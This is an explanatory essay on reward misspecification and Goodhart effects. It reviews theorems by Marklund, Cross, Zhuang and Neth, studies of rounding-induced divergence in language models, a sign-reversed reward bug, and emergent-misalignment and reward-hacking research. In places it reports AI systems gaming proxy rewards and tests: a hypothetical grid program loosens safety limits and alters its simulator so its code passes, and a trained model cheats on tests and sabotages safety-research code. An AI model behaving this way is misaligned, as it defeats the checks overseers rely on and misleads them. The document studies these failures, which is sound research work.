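In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each step and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that assigns the numbers, called the reward function, is nearly always a proxy for what people want, because nobody can write down everything they want. If a proxy is only slightly wrong about every option, maximizing it leads to a result only slightly worse than the best available. But a reward function may instead be right about most situations and badly wrong about a few.

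### A reward for getting halfway

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. At each step, the agent chooses to stay or try to move on.

- In the common state the true reward is 0, and an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
- In the middle state the true reward is −1, and a move always leads to the goal.
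- At the goal the true reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always tries to move spends 1/ε steps in the common state on average, then one in the middle and one at the goal. Each round trip takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1, so the average is

(M − 1)/(1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a round trip of 102 steps earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. An agent does worst by stopping in the middle state, which earns −1 at every step.

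Now suppose the proxy is correct about the common state and the goal but gives the middle state a reward of x instead of −1.

1. An agent that stays in the middle collects x of proxy reward per step.
2. An agent that keeps moving collects x + M per round trip, or (x + M)/(1/ε + 2) per step.
3. Staying is better, according to the proxy, when x(1/ε + 2) > x + M.
4. Subtracting x from both sides and dividing by 1/ε + 1 gives

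x > εM/(1 + ε).

In the example, the threshold is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. If x is 0.19, the agent that maximizes the proxy does exactly what the designer wants. If x is 0.20, the agent settles permanently in the middle state, and the true average falls from 0.19 to −1.

At the threshold, the true average reward drops suddenly by 1.186, slightly less than the 1.198 by which the proxy overrates the middle state. An error of this size matters because the agent reaches the goal only once in 102 steps, so the reward of 20 averages about 0.2 per step, whereas the agent can collect the middle state's reward at every step. The error is therefore much larger than the goal's value per step, even though it is small compared with 20.

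Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. First, some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, the agent can often visit states that can lead to high reward later but whose own reward is well below average.

### Why designers overrate the middle state

A state's value is the total reward, above the long-run average, that an ideal agent can expect from that state on. In the example, the middle state is worth 18.6 more than the common state, and the goal is worth 19.8 more. The middle state is worth almost as much as the goal because the goal is one step away. Anyone who rewards states by how promising they are will therefore reward the middle state far too much.

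A proxy conflates reward with value to degree β if it ranks behaviour in the same way as

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 0.06 is enough to make the agent stop in the middle. The critical β is roughly 1/M + ε, so it becomes arbitrarily small when the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that for any fixed degree of conflation, the agent ends up at −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

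They also show how a common training method can produce the error. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The fitting usually assumes that people add up the rewards within each stretch. Suppose they also consider how promising its final state is. If both stretches are a single step from the same starting state, the reward for that state cancels out, leaving only the difference in promise between the two final states. With enough such comparisons, the program learns the value function itself, up to a constant, and this is used as the reward. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, the agent then stops in the middle whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

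The proof assumes unlimited data and people who judge the promise of each state correctly, but there is some evidence from real training. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. To finish the level in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye it moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him. Marklund and colleagues attribute both behaviors to conflation, although they suspect that the second agent also earned reward for near misses, which is a separate error. They add that their theorem covers only the three-state world, and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real reward functions exactly.

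Their hypothetical example of a therapy program shows what the same mistake could do outside a game. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A program rewarded for each minute of resistance can keep earning reward from a patient who never improves, but stops earning it when a patient is cured and leaves.

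Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a method for rewarding intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best. The designer scores each state by how promising it is, adds reward when the score rises, and subtracts the same amount when it falls back. Staying in the middle state then earns no bonus, and the gains and losses over a round trip cancel. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle with a reward for moving closer to its destination but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

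### A target that is wrong about one outcome

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider entire states of the world instead of individual steps. Let f be the value that people assign to each state and g the agent's target. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target g, a starting probability distribution that gives every state some chance, and a power k of zero or more, and returns a new distribution. The rule must meet four conditions.

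1. At power zero, the distribution stays as it was.
2. More power never lowers the average of g.
3. As k grows without limit, all the probability moves to states where g is as close as one likes to its highest value.
4. The average of g approaches that highest value too.

A target g is catastrophic for f if increasing power drives the average of f to its lowest possible value for every starting distribution and every optimizer. A weaker version requires only that the average of f end up at or below some level η.

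The designers can't make sure that g equals f, but they can test whether g is close to f. Each theorem defines closeness differently and shows when a catastrophic target can still pass the test.

In the finite case, the world has N states with values between 0 and 1, and g passes if it disagrees with f about at most a fraction β of them. Suppose that people consider no state perfect, so f is always below 1, and that they don't value all states equally. Then a catastrophic target can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N. If β is below 1/N, no disagreement is allowed, so g must equal f. If β is at least 1/N, one disagreement is allowed, so g can equal f everywhere except in the worst state, where it is 1. That state is then the unique maximum of g, so every optimizer ends up there.

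Perfect states offer some protection. A catastrophic target must differ from f on all of them, because otherwise an optimizer could settle on one and people would get exactly what they want. It must also promote a bad state. If f takes at least three different values and P states are perfect, a catastrophic target can pass only when β is at least (P + 1)/N. With 20 perfect states out of 1,000, this minimum is 2.1 per cent.

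Cross and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a program that controls a railway switch for each of two trains. Both trains can go straight, one can take a slower route, or both can turn and crash.

| State | Value to people | Agent's target |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One of their optimizers, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kg) and rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. This is the formula for the magnet, with g in place of minus the energy and k in place of 1/T. If all four states start equally likely, the results are as follows.

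| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people | Average value if the target were f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The two targets already differ at power 1, but the mistaken one does little damage. The crash scores 0.1 more than the best state, so it is e^(0.1k) times as likely. This factor is large only when k is well above 10, which resembles the 1/d rule for random draws.

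With two switches, the test has to detect an error in one of four states. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and a test that allows even one error in a million accepts a catastrophic target.

### Thin spikes

The second theorem by Cross and colleagues concerns continuous worlds, in which a state is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1. Both f and g are continuous functions that reach 0 and 1. The designers draw states from some probability density and accept g if the chance that it differs from f by more than α is below β. For any f, and however small α and β are, at least one catastrophic target passes this test.

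The proof constructs one:

1. Flatten f slightly at the top and bottom, so that it never quite reaches 1 or 0. Flattening by no more than α/2 stays within the tolerance.
2. Choose a state b where f is 0, and add a narrow spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, so that the new function still covers the full range.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that the chance of drawing a state from either is below β.

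The result passes the test, and its only maximum is at the worst state.

In many dimensions, such a spike can take up very little volume without being very thin. With ten coordinates, a ball of radius 0.1 is a fifth as wide as the world in every direction but takes up only about one part in 4 billion of the volume. Even a designer who could guarantee that g never changes steeply would therefore have to test an enormous number of states to rule out such a spike.

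Both tests limit how often g is wrong, but not how far off it is. In the railway example, g is wrong about one state by the full width of the scale. The earlier 2d limit on losses would rule out catastrophic targets for any d below half the range of f, but it applies only if g is within d of f in every state, including the crash. Random sampling of states cannot guarantee this. The designers would need to know something about how g works, or search for its errors as hard as the agent will search for high scores.

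### Omitted attributes and wrong weights

An earlier result deals with proxies that leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. People want more of every attribute, but each one uses up limited resources. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. The first of their main theorems is that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. Neth restates the main theorems and reproduces the proof of the first in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

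1. Suppose that an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lower it a little. The proxy stays the same, and some resources become free.
3. Spend them on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy rises.
4. The state was therefore not the best one by the proxy after all.

Neth, a philosopher, gives an example with two attributes, x and y, neither of which can be negative. Resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the true utility is x + y. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that includes only x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at x = y = 3, true utility would fall from 6 to 4.25.

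Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to show that optimizing such a proxy eventually does harm. They proved that true utility can fall below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if a 

compactness condition holds, which they consider plausible. The condition requires that, for any level of true utility, the states above that level that resources allow form a closed and bounded set.

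Neth has two objections. First, the condition can hold without the proxy causing harm. If the example starts at x = y = 2 instead, optimizing the proxy raises the true utility from 4 to 4.25, because y can't fall below zero. Second, the condition is too demanding, since no utility function with a worst possible level can satisfy it. If we compress x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states, the proxy does the same damage as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

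Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Given the first theorem, this almost immediately implies that optimizing the proxy ends in a worse state than the present one. The argument then depends on whether the condition holds for a particular proxy. That is easy to believe for a university department that counts publications and ignores their quality, but much less obvious for a proxy that omits something minor. He also notes that all these results concern the long run and don't indicate how soon the decline begins.

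He also points out that a proxy can include every attribute and still give them the wrong weights. The third theorem by Cross and colleagues covers this case, in which people and the agent both want more of every attribute but may trade them off differently. Such an agent always ends up on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. If the set of feasible states is bounded, there is a proxy of this kind that lowers human value to η or less exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

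One direction of the proof is simple. The agent's optimum lies on the frontier, so if that outcome is bad, the frontier must contain a bad point. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any bad point on the frontier and construct a surface that touches the feasible set only there. They then build a target that increases in every attribute and has this surface as one of its contours, so its only maximum over the feasible set is the bad point. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing program could sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, even though its target includes both.

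Neth's example shows how wrong the weights would have to be. In it, the agent maximizes x + wy, while people want it to maximize x + y.

| Weight w on y | True utility x + y at the agent's optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.644 |
| 0.9 | 6.640 |
| 0.5 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.05 |
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 |

A weight that is off by a tenth does almost no harm, and y disappears only when the weight is 19 times too small. The frontier here is curved, so a small change in the weights moves the optimum only slightly. If it were straight, the same change could move the optimum from one end to the other. The worst possible outcome overall is harder to reach this way. It requires a feasible state that is neither strictly better nor strictly worse on all attributes than any other state, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

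### How much a designer would have to specify

One can start with a safe result and calculate how much information a proxy must contain to achieve it, instead of starting with a proxy and looking for its errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does this for reward functions that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

An agent that acts at random, like an untrained robot, falls over and does no damage. An agent that understands the world perfectly and maximizes a randomly chosen reward function rearranges the world to suit that function, and the result is probably terrible. An outcome can be called catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold somewhere between what these two agents achieve. For example, a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid might earn reward for fewer outages. Most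 outages are protective shutdowns, so a program competent enough to get its changes accepted loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward function:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. D is the information needed to lift the result from what a random target achieves to the safety threshold. If safe outcomes make up a fraction p of the total and the designer wants a safe one with probability q, then

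D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A special case in the paper shows why D is multiplied by 1/a. All outcomes are divided into 1/a groups, and only one group will turn out to be within the agent's reach. The designer has to write the reward function before anyone knows which group that is. The agent will choose whichever outcome scores highest within that group, so the highest scorer in every group needs to be safe. That takes D bits per group, or D/a bits in total.

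Suppose that one outcome in a million is safe, that the designer would accept even odds of a safe outcome, and that the agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of one in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, and the total is 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. That is a lot of information about someone's preferences, though a phone could store it. The bound becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are far rarer or each outcome is far harder to reach, which Marklund and colleagues think is realistic. For their grid program, an outcome is a record of everything that will happen to the software. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them.

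The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward function in advance and never corrects it.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best behaviour by the proxy.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which implies that a designer who has marked one blackout as bad has given no information about the next. Human preferences are far more regular than that, and training relies on this regularity.

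Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a cluster. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally easy to reach, so a cluster is no easier to reach than one of its members. That seems doubtful for broad clusters. A capable agent may have little chance of producing one exact record of the grid's next ten years but an excellent chance of producing some record in which the lights stay on. If it can reach the easiest cluster half the time, the bound in the numerical example falls from 9 billion bits to about 18 bits.

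### Why limited capability can help

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive level of optimization pressure, gives a better result than an agent without information would achieve. The theorem requires that there be finitely many possible outcomes and behaviours, and that some behaviours that look equally good in advance may not actually be equally good. The paper's limited agent balances its proxy reward against a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour, which leads to the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann optimizer.

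A larger version of the railway shows why an intermediate amount can be best. Suppose there are a million states, half worth 0.9 to people and half worth 0.4. The target scores every state correctly except one, a crash, which is worth 0 but scores 1.

| Power k | Average value to people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 131 | about 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.001 |

At power 20, the optimizer has moved nearly all the probability to the good states, and the crash is still too rare to matter. At power 131, the chance of a crash is about 50%. With a trillion states and still a single error, it reaches 50% at a power of about 269. Making the error a million times rarer therefore only about doubles the safe power, for the same reason that better measurements extend a chaotic forecast so little.

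The theorem doesn't specify the right amount of pressure, though, or guarantee a large improvement. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. With the four-state railway, no amount of optimization helps. The average value to people falls below 0.50 as soon as k is above zero, because the proxy is wrong about one state in four.

Marklund and colleagues mention that designers can limit an agent in practice by keeping it close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early. They would also like designers to keep correcting the reward function while the agent is working. Neth considers a similar approach of optimizing the proxy until things get worse, then stopping and constructing a better one. This works only if people notice the decline in time and the agent lets them switch it off.

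### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues prove that some harmful targets can pass the designers' tests, but they say this doesn't make such targets likely. They write that their result for the continuous case shows "only that they exist". They describe the target with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural targets would serve people well if the test were strict.

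The spike is harmful because its designer put it in the worst possible place. Suppose instead that training gives a score of 1 to one of the four railway states, chosen at random. The agent then ends up in a random state, and the average value to people is 0.50, the same as without any optimization. This error wastes the agent's ability but causes a crash only one time in four.

Whether an error in a random place is a disaster depends on how a random state compares with the present one. Marklund and colleagues assume in their 2026 paper that almost every state an agent could bring about is far worse than today's world. If so, an error doesn't have to be in the worst place to be catastrophic. The railway has only four states, three of them acceptable, so we can't use it to settle the question.

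Cross and colleagues say that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the targets that training might produce. The obvious choice is to give simpler functions more weight, since there is evidence that neural networks tend to learn them, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. One can make the probability of any given function as high or as low as one likes by choosing the language, formally a universal Turing machine. An estimate would therefore need a description of what counts as simple for a particular training process, and nobody has one that is precise enough.

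Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. The paper argues that a strong form of the law, in which more optimization makes things progressively worse for people, is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization. It also argues that the gap between proxy and intention is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result, and that nobody can determine in advance where the decline begins. The argument rests on plausibility and does not use a distribution over targets.

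They add that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite. Even a perfect reward function would therefore not guarantee the intended behaviour. These limits also make the theorems harder to apply, since the theorems describe agents that maximize their target perfectly or come arbitrarily close. A system that only roughly pursues its reward function may never find the spike, or may pursue something the reward function doesn't describe.

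Conflating reward with value seems more likely than the other errors here because it has a known cause. People favour promising positions, the standard fitting procedure counts that preference as reward, and the error falls on states that an agent can revisit repeatedly. How often this leads to serious harm outside games is still unknown, and Marklund and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

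## Neural networks: rounding errors, perturbed weights and changed rewards

A neural network is a computer program, and engineers design computers so that small physical disturbances die out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) contrasted computers with the rest of the physical world, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He called a computer a discrete-state machine because it jumps from one definite state to another. His simplest example was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second. If the wheel ends up very slightly out of place, the click pulls it back, so the error does not carry into the next step. Turing knew that no real machine is exactly discrete, but he argued that reasonably accurate knowledge of a computer's present state is still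 enough to predict its state any number of steps later.

This protects a computer from errors smaller than the gap between two states, but not from a change from one state to another. Lorenz's computer would have repeated its simulated weather exactly if he had typed in all six digits, but he entered a different number.

Language models also run on discrete machines, but rounding differences can lead the same model to give different answers to the same question even when nothing in the program is random. Rounding errors and changes in the reward have very different effects, and only changes in the reward carry information about what anyone wants from the network.

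### How a rounding error changes a sentence

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. This involves no random choice, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

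Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The smallest number above 1 that it can store is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, while adding either of them to 1 first gives a total of 1.

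1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer stores 1.0078.
2. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer here, about 1.0043.

Each score in a language model depends on sums of thousands of terms, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits among many parallel units. How it splits them depends on the type of processor, how many there are, and how many requests they handle at once. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers process requests from different users together, so one user's request can change the order of the additions behind another user's answer. The whole batch may be processed deterministically, but no user knows what else is in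 it.

Most of these errors have no effect on the text. Suppose that token a has the highest score, z(a), and that rounding differently changes the scores of a and a rival b by Δz(a) and Δz(b). Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, point out that b overtakes a exactly when

Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b).

In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, scores typically changed by about 0.026, which could reverse a lead of 0.001 but not a lead of 1.

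Yuan and colleagues report that a model chose different words at such a near-tie in two runs of the same prompt. In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The two runs then continued from different text, because a language model chooses each new token based on its earlier output.

Choosing a token therefore has much the same effect as the click of Turing's wheel. It removes the rounding error when one token is clearly ahead, but in a near-tie the error can change which word is chosen. Du and colleagues found that the leading token was ahead by less than 0.001 at about 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of steps. If the figure is 1 per cent and near-ties occur independently, a text of 100 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a text of 1,000 tokens almost certainly does.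 Not every near-tie changes the word, but the greater chance of near-ties in longer texts helps to explain why models that write out long chains of reasoning are especially prone to diverge.

### How often answers diverge, and what happens to accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them trained to reason at length. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. When one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ran in BF16, its answers to over 90 per cent of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH500 test diverged between setups. In FP32, its answers to only 11 problems (2.2 per cent) diverged.

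The next table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
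| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a coin toss decided whether each answer was right, the score would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. So rounding made that model's results about as variable as they could be if chance decided each problem independently. On MATH500, coin tosses would give a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and all four models varied less than that. With enough problems, most of the variation averages out, as it does over many spins of Poincaré's dial.

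Du and colleagues kept the hardware the same and switched between BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps but a smaller range. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit. Switching formats changed the text produced for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware instead, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

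In the later study, TinyLlama's answers to 59 of 100 mathematics problems differed between formats. Rounding errors had built up in its internal layers by about the same amount whether or not the answers diverged. The answers diverged where the top token had only a small lead over the second, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. Recalculating the final scores in FP32 only at near-ties raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63. Recalculating them at every step raised it to 60, because this also shifted scores at steps where the two formats had already agreed. Running everything in FP32 made all 100 answers identical, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory use and running time.

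Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but only 18 of these were the same problems. The model did poorly in both and was prompted without its usual chat format. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was prompted with its usual chat format, got 66 per cent right, and only 2 per cent of its answers changed between right and wrong. In a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the same text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2 per cent of the tasks, but the programs passed or failed alike on 97.6 per cent.

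Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has argued that engineers should treat such variation as a bug, and has shown that fixing the order of the additions can remove it. Joshi and colleagues disagree, because they think it matters more that the range of answers and their meaning stay stable. They also warn that testing one fixed answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally. This warning applies whether or not rounding variation is a bug, since most people use language models with some deliberate randomness.

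### Training runs that start almost identically

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. These steps reduce the network's loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. Two ordinary training runs differ in many ways, such as the order in which they use the data. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all but one of these differences.

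1. They trained a network up to some point and made two copies.
2. They changed the weights of one copy slightly.
3. They trained both copies to the end with the same data in the same order and the same random choices, on software set to give exactly repeatable results.
4. They compared the two finished networks.

Without the change in the second step, the copies stayed exactly identical. Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. The smallest change altered one weight in about a million, by an amount well below the noise that hardware ordinarily introduces. It still reliably led to a different network when made at the start of training. Changes of the same size had much less effect when made after 0.5 per cent of training, or 125 of 25,000 steps. When the change was made halfway through, the final networks differed noticeably only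 if it was about a tenth as large as the initial weights.

Deciding whether two networks are "different" is harder than it sounds, so Kwok and colleagues used four measures:

- the distance between the two sets of weights;
- the loss barrier, which measures how much worse a blend of the two networks performs than the networks themselves;
- the loss barrier after matching up the neurons, because one can reorder a network's neurons without changing what it does;
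- the difference between the networks' internal responses to the same pictures.

If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the loss, the barrier is the largest value of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for any α between 0 and 1. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same valley, and a high one means there is a ridge between them. Early changes led to high barriers, which did not shrink when the researchers matched up the neurons. The internal responses differed as well. Averaging the outputs of the two networks also gave better accuracy the more their internal responses differed, as one would expect if they made different mistakes.

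Despite the name "butterfly effect", neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. The experiments therefore show strong amplification, but not the kind of chaos found in planets and colliding balls. Kwok and colleagues don't know what causes the growth they observed.

The finished networks were about equally good. In the standard setup, average accuracy on new pictures was 89 per cent, with almost no variation. With other training methods or network shapes, it stayed between 88 and 90 per cent. The two networks in a pair also had nearly the same loss. Similarly, in Chatterjee's random paths, a little noise changes the best path but hardly changes its score.

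Networks that have already had a lot of training are often much harder to push into another valley, but there are exceptions. Kwok and colleagues took a larger image network trained on one set of pictures and trained it further on another. Changes of up to 1 per cent of the initial weight scale left no measurable barrier, although the weights still ended up some distance apart. But for the language model BERT, the version with the most previous training had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks they tried. They saw a similar pattern in OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters.

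Networks with nearly equal average scores can behave differently on unusual inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The training data contained few examples showing how to handle such cases, so the random differences in training determined how each copy handled them.

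None of this shows that a rounding error can give a network a different goal. McCoy and colleagues measured a grammatical skill, and Kwok and colleagues measured weights, losses and internal responses. But a goal also covers unfamiliar outcomes, where training gives the least guidance.

### A reward with its sign reversed

Changing the reward pushes every training step in a new direction, so the effects don't average out over steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an extreme example that OpenAI produced by accident. OpenAI was training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the best. A second network learned from these choices to predict how much people would like any continuation y, and its prediction r(y) became the reward.

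To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives y a probability ρ(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), the total reward is

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y)e^(r(y)/β). This is the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example, with power k = 1/β. In the ordinary sentiment runs, they adjusted β until the average of ln(π/ρ) was 10. Choosing the best of n samples gives an average of about ln n − 1 for large n, so training moved the model about as far as choosing the best of 60,000 would.

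Then someone reorganized the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. By itself, this would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would have earned reward for moving away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty was reversed twice and still kept the text natural, while the model now earned reward for whatever people would like least.

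The people rating the text had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested letting raters halt a training run, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

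Reversing the sign gave the highest reward to the worst text because people had already taught the reward network which text was worst. A random error would be unlikely to do this. Better information about people's preferences would have made the reversed reward more harmful. A reversed sign may be a tiny change to the code, but it greatly changes the training target. The incident was a single accident with no control run, and the paper describes it in only one paragraph.

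### The same code for a different purpose

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning, for example, that they expressed hostility to people or offered harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

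In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. Training on these examples produced almost no misaligned answers. The model learned to write the same flawed code in both cases, so the flaws alone can't explain the difference. The result depended on whether writing the code made the assistant in the examples seem deceptive or helpful.

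The added reason is a small part of each example, but it appears in all 6,000 and always points the same way. That makes it closer to the wider red sections on Poincaré's dial, and quite unlike a rounding error.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports a related result for reinforcement learning. The researchers started with a model that had been given documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the test software counts it as a success. They then trained the model on programming tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where such cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12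 per cent of the time.

They then added a single line to the model's training instructions, saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, for instance because it would help the researchers understand their tasks. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the cheating were essentially unchanged, like the flawed code in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, and in both experiments the stated purpose made most of the difference.

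A likely explanation is that the text a model first learns from links dishonest acts with dishonest characters. Rewarding unexplained cheating during training strengthens that association, while giving the model permission to cheat breaks it. But Anthropic's experiment was less natural than its title suggests, because the researchers themselves had supplied the documents on cheating.

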